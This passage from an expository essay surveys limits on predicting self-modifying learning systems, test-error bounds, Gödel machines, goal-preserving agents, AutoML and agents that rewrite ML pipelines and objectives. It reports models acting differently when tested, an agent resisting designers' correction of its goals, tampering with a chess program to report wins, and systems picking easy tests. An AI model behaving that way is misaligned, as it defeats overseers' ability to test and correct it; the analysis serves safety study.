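That doesn't follow, because the theorem assumes that the rewriting rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and engineers can choose a rule that never does. Suppose a spam filter can rewrite itself in any other way, but the rewriting program always adds the same last step, which raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1. However often the filter changes, its scores will stay within that range, and the proof takes two lines. A fixed speed limit for the delivery robot would work in the same way. The safety properties that can be guaranteed this way are simple, and nobody has found a last step that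 ensures a system does no harm. Even so, whether a guarantee still holds after self-modification depends on the property and the rewriting rule, and engineers have some control over both.

### Computational irreducibility

A prediction that is possible in principle may still take as much computation as running the system. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if working out what it will do always takes almost as many steps as the system itself. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that all update at once, each by a fixed rule based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Some of these automata produce simple repeating patterns, and one can work out a distant row directly, as Wolfram notes one can do for the orbit of an idealised planet. Others seem to have no shortcut, though for many of them this is a judgement from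 watching them run, because it is difficult to prove that no shortcut exists.

Training a neural network is probably similar. Nobody has a formula that gives the weights after a million training steps without running those steps. But a developer who trains a system before releasing it has already run them, and can test the finished model on any input she likes. Irreducibility is a greater obstacle to predicting a system that keeps learning from its users, because the data it will learn from is still unknown.

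People also rarely need to know every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks and looked for a simpler automaton that reproduced the behaviour of the blocks. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable at this coarser level. One is rule 110, in which a cell turns black unless it and its two neighbours are all the same colour or only the left neighbour is black. *Prediction* (2010) compares this with the air in an office. Each of the roughly 10^25 molecules follows a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but people can easily predict the temperature.

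In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram agrees that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects we can learn something about with little computation. But the harm we worry about may not lie in one of these pockets. For example, a coarse description of a delivery robot might predict its average speed well but its collisions badly.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

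Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if its goals are known. The argument is based on intelligence instead of computation. A superintelligence is defined as a system smarter than any human, but a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

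This argument shows at most that a person will get some of the system's decisions wrong, because the contradiction arises only if she can predict all of them. She can predict that a superintelligent car will stop at a red light without being superintelligent herself. The argument also leaves out the possibility that she runs a copy of the system and reads its decision from the output. And it depends on how intelligent the system is, not on who designed its learning algorithm, so a superintelligence with a human-written algorithm would be just as hard to predict.

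Yampolskiy does not deny that better-than-random statistical prediction is possible, and he quotes at length writers who think much is predictable. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared the future after superintelligence to an opaque wall, because an author cannot write the plans of a character much cleverer than herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, noticed "a weird balance" in such cases between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

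Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, a player who is rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A spectator who barely knows the rules can therefore expect the stronger player to take about 91 points from 100 games, although he could not predict her next move. With a gap of 800 points the expected score is 0.99. As the stronger player improves, her moves may become harder for him to guess, but her results become easier.

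To make such a prediction about an AI system, one needs to know what it is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. The spectator knows that chess players want to win and can judge their skill by ratings based on earlier games. If the system has the wrong objective, the predictable outcome is a bad one, as with the delivery robot. If nobody knows what the system is trying to achieve, nobody can make this kind of prediction.

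Understanding a system's surroundings also makes it easier to predict. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people understand chemistry well enough to know that even an arbitrarily clever agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. They understand human psychology much less well, so they can be less confident that they have thought of every way a clever system might persuade someone. A system confined to a well-understood task is therefore easier to predict than one that negotiates with people, even if both use the same learning algorithm.

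The same limitation applies to machines that design other machines. According to what Yampolskiy calls Vinge's Principle, an agent that designs another agent, or rewrites its own code, has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Like its makers, a system that chooses its own learning algorithm can't work out everything it will do under the new algorithm, so it also has to rely on tests or proofs.

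### What 10,000 test cases establish

Testing can give a numerical bound on how often a system will fail. Suppose that a frozen system has a true error rate p, and that its makers try it on n cases drawn independently from the conditions in which it will work. Let p̂ be the share of test cases it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that p̂ is far from p:

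P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To have 95 per cent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

For 10,000 cases this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. If the system makes 200 mistakes in the test, an error rate of 2 per cent, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3.4 per cent. This calculation, like the simpler one for the spam filter, holds whatever learning algorithm produced the system.

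The margin grows if the makers use the same test to choose among many candidates, because the winner may have been lucky. With 1,000 candidates, they can allow each one a thousandth of the 5 per cent risk, which gives

ε = √(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/20,000)

or about 0.023. So the measured error rates of all 1,000 candidates, including the winner, lie within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones with 95 per cent confidence. Even a million candidates would raise the margin only to about 3.0 points, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

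This version requires that the candidates do not depend on the test cases. In a search for learning algorithms they often do, because the program uses earlier candidates' scores to propose later ones. The count of 1,000 is then too low, because it omits the candidates the program would have proposed if the scores had been different. The simplest remedy is to set aside 10,000 cases that the search never uses and test only the winner on them, which brings the margin back to 1.4 points.

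### Where the statistical reply fails

The weakest assumption is that future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose the system gets 2 per cent of cases like those in the test wrong, but 5 per cent of the cases after release are of a new kind, and it gets all of these wrong. Its overall error rate is then 6.9 per cent, well outside the margin. A larger test using only the old kinds of case would not have revealed this.

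Learning after release causes a different problem, because the system in use is no longer the one its makers tested. They can reduce this problem by letting the system change only at fixed times and testing each version before it goes into use. If they update it every night and test each version on 10,000 fresh cases, all 365 measurements in a year will be within about 2.2 percentage points of the true rates, with 95 per cent confidence. But this requires 3.65 million labelled cases a year, and it doesn't work for a system that changes from one customer to the next.

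A system may also behave differently when people are testing it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Melo and colleagues describe how something similar could happen unintentionally, with a large model pursuing the desired objective during training and switching to another one in use. Hoeffding's inequality cannot rule this out, because the cases that matter differ from the test cases in the respect that changes the system's behaviour. This is especially a problem if a machine designed the learning algorithm, because the people testing the system may know little about what the algorithm tends to produce.

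Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing even when every assumption holds. If a system gets through 10,000 independent cases without a disaster, its makers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If it handles a million cases a day, it could still cause up to about 300 disasters a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million cases without a disaster. For such risks, fixed limits on what the system can do are usually more informative than tests.

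The inequality also assumes that someone draws the cases fairly, and a system that sets its own test may choose only easy ones.

### Can a system choose its standards all the way up?

A system that chooses its own tests still needs a standard for choosing between them. If it also chooses this standard, it needs another for that choice, and so on. The series can end with a standard that the system did not choose, or with an arbitrary choice, such as a random one. It can also be circular, with a standard chosen because it meets its own criteria. But the rule "use whichever test gives me the highest score" also meets its own criteria, so meeting them is no evidence that a standard is good.

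Handing the decision to another machine does not end the regress either. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to fully audit a general AI system would have to be a general AI system itself, so it would need a supervisor too. This is a good argument against relying on a chain of supervisors for complete certainty. But a supervisor with a more limited task, such as comparing answers with a list that people have checked, need not be a general AI system.

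*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a simple method for acting in the world, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

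The search program looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would give a higher u than keeping the current software and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, even the search program. The comparison includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite, so the machine does not simply take the first improvement it finds. The proof must also account for the later rewrites that the present one makes possible. Schmidhuber says this collapses all levels of learning to learn into one.

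The machine may even replace u, but only if the new utility function is provably better according to the old one. It therefore judges each new utility function by the one before it, starting with the u that the programmers wrote.

An outsider could not say in advance which rewrites a Gödel machine would make, but if its axioms were true and consistent, she would know that each rewrite raised the expected value of u, and could sometimes infer more. In Schmidhuber's example, the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, so the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof search. The condition on the axioms is demanding, because a valid proof from a false description of the world guarantees nothing about what will happen there. The machine must also skip any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Schmidhuber is not very worried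 about Rice's theorem, because the theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs and a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent free to change its goals would do so depends on how it evaluates the future. In their model, an agent modifies itself when one of its actions replaces its utility function or its policy, which maps everything it has experienced to its next action. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a program that adjusts its behaviour by a fixed learning rule still follows a single policy.

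Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. To add some numbers to the example, let γ be 0.9. A utility of 1 at every step is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose playing chess without using the command earns 0.5 a step on average, which is worth 5, and an agent that no longer tried to play well would earn only 0.1 a step, which is worth 1.

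Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It expects 10 if it types the command and 5 if it doesn't, so it types the command. A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and expects its future self to act on the new one. It therefore expects 1 if it types the command and 5 if it doesn't, so it leaves its goals alone. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that its behaviour will stay the same after the change. It expects 5 either way, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.

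Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. They show that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. This supports AI researcher Steve Omohundro's earlier argument that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals, but only for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goals. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

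Stable goals make an agent easier to predict, but they don't make it safe. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out every form of cheating. A realistic chess agent might alter the chess program to report a win after every move, even though it would not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

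## What does automated machine learning choose, and what do people still decide?

The agents in those theorems may rewrite anything, including their own goals, but the software that companies and researchers use to automate machine learning has less freedom. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is a search. A person supplies a search space (the options the program may try), a score for comparing them and a limit on computing time. The program tries options until the time runs out and returns the one with the best score. For years, people wrote out the whole search space in advance. With language models that write code, the search space can now include almost anything that can be programmed, which changes what people can know about the result beforehand.

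### Choosing from a menu

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the problem its standard form. Their tool picked a learning algorithm from WEKA, a free machine-learning package, and set its hyperparameters at the same time. It looks for

(Â, λ̂) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ_A of (1/K) Σᵢ L(A_λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), with i running from 1 to K

Here 𝒜 is the menu of learning algorithms and A is one of them. Λ_A is the set of hyperparameter settings that A allows, λ is one such setting, and A_λ is the algorithm run with that setting. The program divides the labelled data into K equal parts, called folds. Vᵢ is the i-th fold, used for validation, and Tᵢ is the rest of the data, used for training. L is the loss, here the share of examples in Vᵢ that the model produced by A_λ from Tᵢ gets wrong. The sum and the factor 1/K give the average loss over the folds. "Argmin" means the algorithm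 and setting that make this average smallest, and the hats mark them.

Suppose the owner of the spam filter has 3,000 labelled emails and sets K to 3. The program trains a filter by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 on 2,000 emails and tests it on the other 1,000. It does this three times, so that each email is used for testing once. If the error rates are 4, 5 and 6 per cent, this option's score is the average, 5 per cent. A decision tree that averages 4 per cent on the same folds would have a better score.

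Auto-WEKA could select from 39 classifiers. Of these, 27 could work alone, and the others modified or combined them. Auto-sklearn, a similar tool from 2015, offered 15 classifiers and 18 ways of preparing the data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. So machines have been choosing their own learning algorithms since at least 2012, if "choosing" means selecting from a list that people wrote. People fix everything else in the formula, including the loss, before the search starts.

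### Three ways to search

Even with only two values for each of 110 hyperparameters, there could be about 10^33 combinations, so no program can try them all. Bayesian optimisation, the method behind Auto-WEKA, uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It works in a loop:

1. Train models under a few settings and record their losses.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of any untried setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses its uncertainty.
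3. Pick the setting with the highest expected improvement, train a model under it and add the result to the record.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best loss so far, c_min, counting zero whenever it would fail to beat it. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, this is

EI = σ[uΦ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c_min − μ)/σ

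and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Say the best error rate so far is 5 per cent. One untried setting has a predicted error of 4.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.2, so u = 1 and the expected improvement is 0.22 percentage points. Another has a worse prediction, 5.5 per cent, but a standard deviation of 2. Its expected improvement is 0.57 points, so the program tries it first, because it might turn out to be far better. One of the two versions that Thornton and colleagues used also picks every second setting at random, in case its predictions are misleading.

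Successive halving saves time by abandoning poor candidates early. In an example from *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), the program starts with 81 random settings. After each round, it keeps the best third and triples the number of full passes through the data that each survivor gets.

| Round | Settings left | Units for each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
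| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units if every round starts training from scratch, or 297 if the program saves its models and continues from where they stopped. Training all 81 settings fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times as much as 405 units.

The risk is eliminating a setting that improves slowly. A small step size might be dropped for ranking 30th after one pass, even though it would have been the best after 81. Hyperband therefore runs five versions of the race, from 81 settings with one unit each to 5 settings with the full 81 units from the start. When Li and colleagues tuned a network that reads handwritten digits, the version that began with 27 settings did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know in advance which version to choose.

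Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the wiring of a network. A person draws a template with open positions and lists the operations that may fill them. Seven operations and eight positions give 7^8 possible networks, or about 5.8 million. An evolutionary search trains a small population of these networks. It then repeatedly copies a good one, changes one operation in the copy, trains the copy and discards an older network. DARTS, another method, puts all seven operations into every position at once and multiplies the output of each by a weight. Gradient descent adjusts these weights, and at the end the program keeps the operation with the largest weight in each position. DARTS therefore trains one large network instead of thousands of small ones.

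Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, object that such methods can only "select or remix from a predefined menu of operations". This is a drawback for an engineer who wants new ideas, but it makes the result easier to foresee, because the menu and the template determine every network the methods could produce, even if nobody knows which one they will choose.

### Tables without tuning

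Much of the data in finance, health care and industry comes as tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each characteristic. AutoML was mainly used on such tables, but searching for hyperparameters is becoming less important there as tabular foundation models come into use. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its makers train once, usually on artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels in the others in a single pass, without changing its weights. The owner of the spam filter would give the model the 3,000 labelled emails together with today's unlabelled ones and receive the spam probabilities immediately.

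Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes how a company makes such a model. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds random numbers through it and uses the results as the columns of a table. The network is given some rows with their labels and learns to predict the labels of the rest. The ideal prediction would average over every process that might have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. Nobody could calculate this exactly, but the network approximates it after training on enough tables.

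Kim and colleagues' point that programmers write learning algorithms out step by step is only partly true of this network. Programmers wrote the algorithm that trained it, but nobody wrote the procedure the trained network uses to get from labelled rows to predictions. That procedure is a learning algorithm made by a machine. It is fairly easy to control, because the network's weights are frozen and people can test it as often as they like. People also decide what the artificial tables look like, and the model works well only on real tables that resemble them. Neuralk-AI built ten kinds of artificial test, each aimed at one weakness of these models. In one of them, only three models could learn to tell whether a string of eight bits has an odd or even number of ones.

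Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built TabArena, the usual benchmark, by examining 1,053 datasets by hand and keeping 51. It rates methods on the Elo scale from chess, with 1,000 points assigned to a standard method, the random forest, under default settings. When TabArena launched in 2025, foundation models led on small tables, but combinations of many tuned models did best overall. On 16 November 2026, the top twelve models in each category of the official leaderboard all ran with default settings. Seldon was fourth of 109 entries. The benchmark leaves out data that change over time, so a high rank is not evidence that a model will still predict well when customers change their habits.

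### Agents that write the whole pipeline

A pipeline is everything between the raw files and the predictions: cleaning the data, creating useful columns, training models and combining their outputs. Older AutoML tools assembled pipelines from ready-made parts, whereas a language-model agent writes the code itself, runs it and uses the results to choose what to change.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a problem. Each agent got the task description, the data and 24 hours, and won a medal if its result would have earned one against the human entrants. In a competition with over 1,000 teams, a medal required finishing in the top 10 per cent. The best agent in October 2024 won medals in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. In November 2026, a system that Chen, Peng and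 colleagues built at Google (*Pro² Agent*, 2026) won medals in 70.7 per cent of them in 24 hours, equalling the best earlier result, and in 76.0 per cent in 48 hours.

Pro² Agent first lists problems that might be holding the score back. For each problem, it notes possible remedies and gives each one a belief between 0 and 1. To decide what to try next, it divides the belief by one plus the number of times it has worked on that problem. A remedy with a belief of 0.9 for a problem it has tackled twice gets 0.3, so it ranks below a remedy with a belief of 0.5 for an untouched problem. Three agents, running on two language models, divide the work. One plans, another writes the code and a third checks that only one thing has changed. If the score rises by the expected amount, the system keeps the change and raises the belief. Otherwise it restores the old code and lowers the belief.

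Medals are a rough measure. *MLE-World* (2026) mentions a competition in which 150 teams had perfect scores, so an entry scoring 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal. It also found that one agent won twice as many gold medals as another but produced a valid entry only 78 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the other. Pro² Agent ran only once under each time limit, and its two results differ by four medals. These problems make small differences between the leading agents hard to interpret, but they don't cast doubt on the rise from 17 to over 70 per cent.

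Some agents also do much better with experience. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes one that won medals in 77.3 per cent of the 22 easiest competitions after collecting skills from earlier runs, and in 40.9 per cent when it started without any. Predicting what such an agent will do would require knowing its history as well as its code.

More freedom does not always produce better models. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents a frozen tabular foundation model, TabFM, and let them edit only the steps around it. On a dataset about aerofoil noise, the agents recognised the physical quantities from the column headings and added formulas from acoustics, and in one case the error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. Over the 51 TabArena datasets, the best version raised TabFM's rating from 1,785 to 2,013, while AutoGluon, a leading conventional AutoML tool, reached 1,668. An agent that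 could train any model but had no access to TabFM reached only 1,469, which was 511 points below the 1,980 of a restricted agent using the same language model. About 317 of those points come from TabFM itself, so we can't tell from this experiment how a free agent would have done with TabFM among its tools.

### When the agent rewrites the objective

Two systems for recommending products and videos have gone further and let agents change what the model learns to maximise. In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had agents revise a recommender for up to 50 rounds. The agents changed its architecture and the choice of training examples, and replaced its loss function with another known one. On public data for Amazon books, the top ten recommendations included the user's next choice 6.64 per cent of the time, up from 6.35. Conventional AutoML, confined to a fixed set of options,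 reached 6.30 per cent. The figures for the company's own data can't be right as printed, because they show fewer hits in the top ten than in the top five. In a week-long live test, the new version increased advertising revenue by 1.85 per cent.

Wang and colleagues run a similar system at YouTube. Their agents replaced one human-invented update rule with another, wrote a new type of layer and rewrote the reward, which is the video recommender's objective. The new reward includes a signal for whether the viewer is actively doing something on the site. This reward raised YouTube's main metric by 0.05 per cent and the metric for the page concerned by 0.17 per cent. Both gains are small, but on average the agents' changes did better than 64 per cent of the changes that went live on that page in six months of ordinary work.

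An agent that rewrites the objective cannot use that objective to judge whether the rewrite was an improvement. Wang and colleagues point out that a recommender trained only to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. People therefore still decide how to evaluate the objectives that the agent chooses. Wang and colleagues compare rewards first by separate measures, such as how well the model's predictions match the videos people watch for a long time, and then by the company's business metrics in live tests.

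### What people still supply

The table compares the human inputs in three of these systems.

| Input | TabFM-Auto | Pro² Agent | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 51 benchmark tasks | 75 Kaggle competitions | Ranking videos, with a first research idea from an engineer |
| Data | Fixed tables, which the agent may clean and extend | Competition files, plus methods it finds on the web | User logs, which the agent may search |
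| Metric | The benchmark's | The competition's | A ranked list of business metrics |
| Permitted operations | Edits around one frozen model | Any code that its reviewer passes | Edits to update rule, architecture and reward |
| Stopping rule | 96 trials or 6 hours | 24 or 48 hours | Runs daily, and the agent ends weak experiments |
| Decision to deploy | Does not arise | Does not arise | Engineers review the results of live tests |

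Most of these are engineering choices. Two of the three systems already do without a fixed menu of operations. A time limit is a number in a settings file, and without it the search would continue until someone stopped paying for it. Some agents in the original MLE-bench tests stopped within minutes, although they had been instructed to use the full 24 hours. An agent with a broad enough goal could also look for its own data and problems. YouTube's agent already searches the logs for patterns that might suggest a better reward.

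People still have to set the top-level metric. A machine can choose every measure below it but, as with the Gödel machine, needs some standard to choose by. People can make that standard very broad. "Raise revenue" leaves far more open than "sort these emails correctly", and the broader the metric, the harder it is to predict from it how the system will pursue it. People also have to judge whether a system that scores well is good enough to use. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2023) observes that people may tolerate disliking 40 per cent of the songs a machine recommends, whereas a 20 per cent rate of false positives in recommended convictions would be appalling.

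Before Auto-WEKA ran, anyone could read the list of classifiers it might return. No such list exists for a system that may write any program, so people can't foresee its possible results in the same way. They can still measure its error rate, provided that the agent can't access the test. Chen and colleagues therefore run the grading as a separate service outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which its code runs. Fu and colleagues cut off the network and withheld the test data, but a small gap remained. Their agents searched on one division of each dataset into training and test rows, and the researchers then scored the chosen pipeline on many other divisions, so some rows used to select the pipeline may also have been used to test it. The agents also came first on the one division where this could not happen.

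Limits on behaviour also remain in force if the agent cannot edit them. Wang and colleagues' published prompt includes guardrails, such as a rule that a certain metric must not rise by more than 1 per cent, but these are instructions to a language model. A separate program that blocked any change over the limit would be a much firmer basis for prediction, and would be easy to write.

The decision to deploy has changed more than the table suggests. YouTube's engineers review results at the end, after the agent has trained the new model, assigned real viewers to it and collected their reactions. Those viewers have been using a system that no person had approved. Khuat and colleagues think it unlikely that people will ever give up supervision, and YouTube's engineers have not, but their review now comes after the model's first exposure to the public. Moving the review earlier would be simple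 to program but would take a lot of time. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the human workflow, so an engineer who had to approve each one beforehand would face about 20 every working day.

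## Have machines discovered new learning algorithms?

YouTube's agents replaced one update rule with another, but people had invented both. Other researchers have built searches that produce new update rules, and a few of these rules have beaten the best human designs on the same tasks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early example, a 1994 experiment that evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons. More recent searches have produced rules that train large image classifiers and rules that train agents to play dozens of video games.

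### Two loops

A search for update rules has two loops. In the inner loop, a rule with parameters η trains a model with weights θ:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + U_η(θₖ, Dₖ)

Here Dₖ is the batch of experience at step k, and U_η is the change that the rule makes to the weights. After K steps, the outer loop scores the trained model with a function J and adjusts η to raise the score:

η ← η + β ∇_η J(θ_K)

where β is the step size of the outer loop. The final weights depend on η through every inner step, so the chain rule gives

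∇_η J(θ_K) = (∂θ_K/∂η)ᵀ ∇_θ J(θ_K)

The right factor measures how the score would change if the final weights were slightly different. The left factor measures how the final weights would have differed under a slightly different rule. Their product is called the meta-gradient.

Suppose a model consists of one number θ, its forecast of how many hours a delivery will take. It starts at 0, and the only delivery in the training data took 1 hour. With a loss of ½(θ − 1)², the slope is g = θ − 1. The update rule moves θ downhill by η₁ times the slope, plus a fixed amount η₂ that ignores the slope's size:

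θ ← θ − η₁g − η₂ sign(g)

where sign(g) is 1 if g is positive and −1 if it is negative. Both parameters start at 0.1. In the first inner step g = −1, so θ rises to 0.2. In the second g = −0.8, so θ rises by 0.08 + 0.1 to 0.38.

The outer loop now scores the forecast on a new delivery, which took 0.8 hours, with J = −½(θ − 0.8)². The score is −0.088. A small increase in the final θ would raise the score by 0.42 times that increase. A small increase in η₁ would have raised the final θ by 1.7 times the increase in η₁, and a small increase in η₂ would have raised it by 1.9 times the increase in η₂. The meta-gradient is therefore (0.42 × 1.7, 0.42 × 1.9), or about (0.71, 0.80). With β = 0.1, η₁ and η₂ become 0.171 and 0.180. Starting again from 0, θ moves to 0.35 and then 0.64 in two steps under the new rule, and the score improves to −0.012.

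The outer loop can also work without calculus. If it raises η₁ to 0.11 and repeats both inner steps, the score rises from −0.088 to −0.081, so it keeps the change. Evolutionary search works this way. It needs only the final score, so it can also be used when the rule is a piece of code with no slope to follow.

Researchers have used four main kinds of outer loop.

| Method | What the machine may write | How it improves a rule | What scores the rule |
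|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradients | The weights of a neural network that serves as the update rule | Follows the slope of the score | Reward or loss of the models it trains |
| Black-box evolution | The same kind of network | Tries random changes to its weights | The same, but only the final number matters |
| Program search | A short program made from listed operations | Inserts, deletes or alters single instructions | Usually accuracy on small test problems |
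| Language-model proposals | Any code that fits a given interface | Rewrites earlier code in the light of its scores | Complete training runs on chosen tasks |

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues searched for programs built only from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate program has three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn. Each part is a list of instructions that act on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. The instructions come from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. The operations include no derivatives and no concepts from machine learning.

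People wrote the procedure that scores a program. It runs Setup once, then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, giving the right answer only to Learn. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error. The search starts with a population of empty programs and evolves them much as an architecture search evolves networks, for example by inserting an instruction into a copy of a good program.

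Good programs are rare in this space. Even after Real and colleagues narrowed it to help the search, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method on the simple task of fitting a linear formula. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as tasks became harder.

In one experiment, small neural networks with random weights labelled the data, and the search had to find a program that reproduced their labels. When Real and colleagues used only one such network, the winning program had that network's weights written into it, so it didn't need to learn anything. When they used 100 networks with different weights, no fixed set of weights would work, and the search arrived at backpropagation, the standard way of calculating slopes in a network with several layers. Nobody had built backpropagation into the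 search space. But whether the search produced a learning algorithm depended on the tasks people chose for scoring the programs.

The best evolved program classified 84.1 per cent of test images correctly when choosing between two categories, such as two animals. A hand-designed two-layer network reached 82.2 per cent and a linear model 77.7 per cent. Real and colleagues used as much computing power to tune these models as to find and tune the evolved program. Both were weak baselines even in 2020, and no program in the search space could use convolution, an operation that the best image classifiers of the time relied on. The experiment is better evidence that a machine can rediscover learning algorithms from almost nothing than that it can improve on the best ones.

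### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a rule that people would use, so they gave the search more help. They started it from AdamW, the usual rule for training large neural networks. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the slope and one of the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The search could change this program using 45 mathematical functions. It scored each candidate by training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

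Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but the software skipped duplicates and tested only 20,000 to 30,000. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. In a separate test of random search, Chen and colleagues tried over 2 million programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

The small models were a risky guide. In many runs, the score on them kept rising after the programs had begun to do worse on a larger task. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising programs on tasks about 10 times as large as the originals, then 100 times as large, and dropped those that failed to beat AdamW. They also simplified the winner by hand. With its numbers rounded, it contained the instructions

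m = 0.9v + 0.1g and then v = 1.1m − 0.1g

where g is the current slope and v is a running average of past slopes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives v = 0.99v + 0.01g, so the program needed only one running average. It also divided m by the square root of m², which is a roundabout way to calculate sign(m). Two other functions made no difference to the quality of the trained models, and a third changed a value that the program never used. After the clean-up, the rule, now called Lion, was short:

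u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − α(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is a weight, m is now the running average, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. Suppose m is 0.02 and a new batch gives a slope g of −0.5. Then 0.9m + 0.1g = −0.032, so u = −1 and the weight goes up by α, apart from the pull towards zero. This one batch reverses the direction of the step, but m only falls to 0.0148, so it still reflects the earlier batches.

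Lion raised the accuracy of one standard image classifier from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent. In another experiment, it reached the same accuracy as AdamW with a fifth of the computing power, and it also needs less memory. Google uses it in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights on a very large collection of text, those trained with Lion predicted the text no better than those trained with the comparison rule, though they did slightly better on other language tasks.

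Lion is a new combination of older ideas. An earlier rule called signSGD already used the sign of the slope, and running averages are much older. Chen and colleagues point out that Lion differs from signSGD in using one mixture of past and present slopes for each step and a different mixture to update its running average. A separate evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based steps without starting from Lion, which suggests that the idea is a good one and not an accident of a single search. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later version of Lion that replaces the abrupt sign function with a smoother one, because the original can fail to converge in some models.

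### Neural networks as update rules

Lion is readable because its inventors searched over programs. If the update rule is a neural network instead, it can use more information, but nobody can write it down as a few equations. VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google built in 2022, is a network of this kind. It takes in the slopes and other information about the training run, and its output is the change to each weight. The outer loop used evolution strategies, a form of black-box evolution that updates the rule by

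η ← η + (β/(Nσ)) Σᵢ F(η + σεᵢ) εᵢ, with i running from 1 to N

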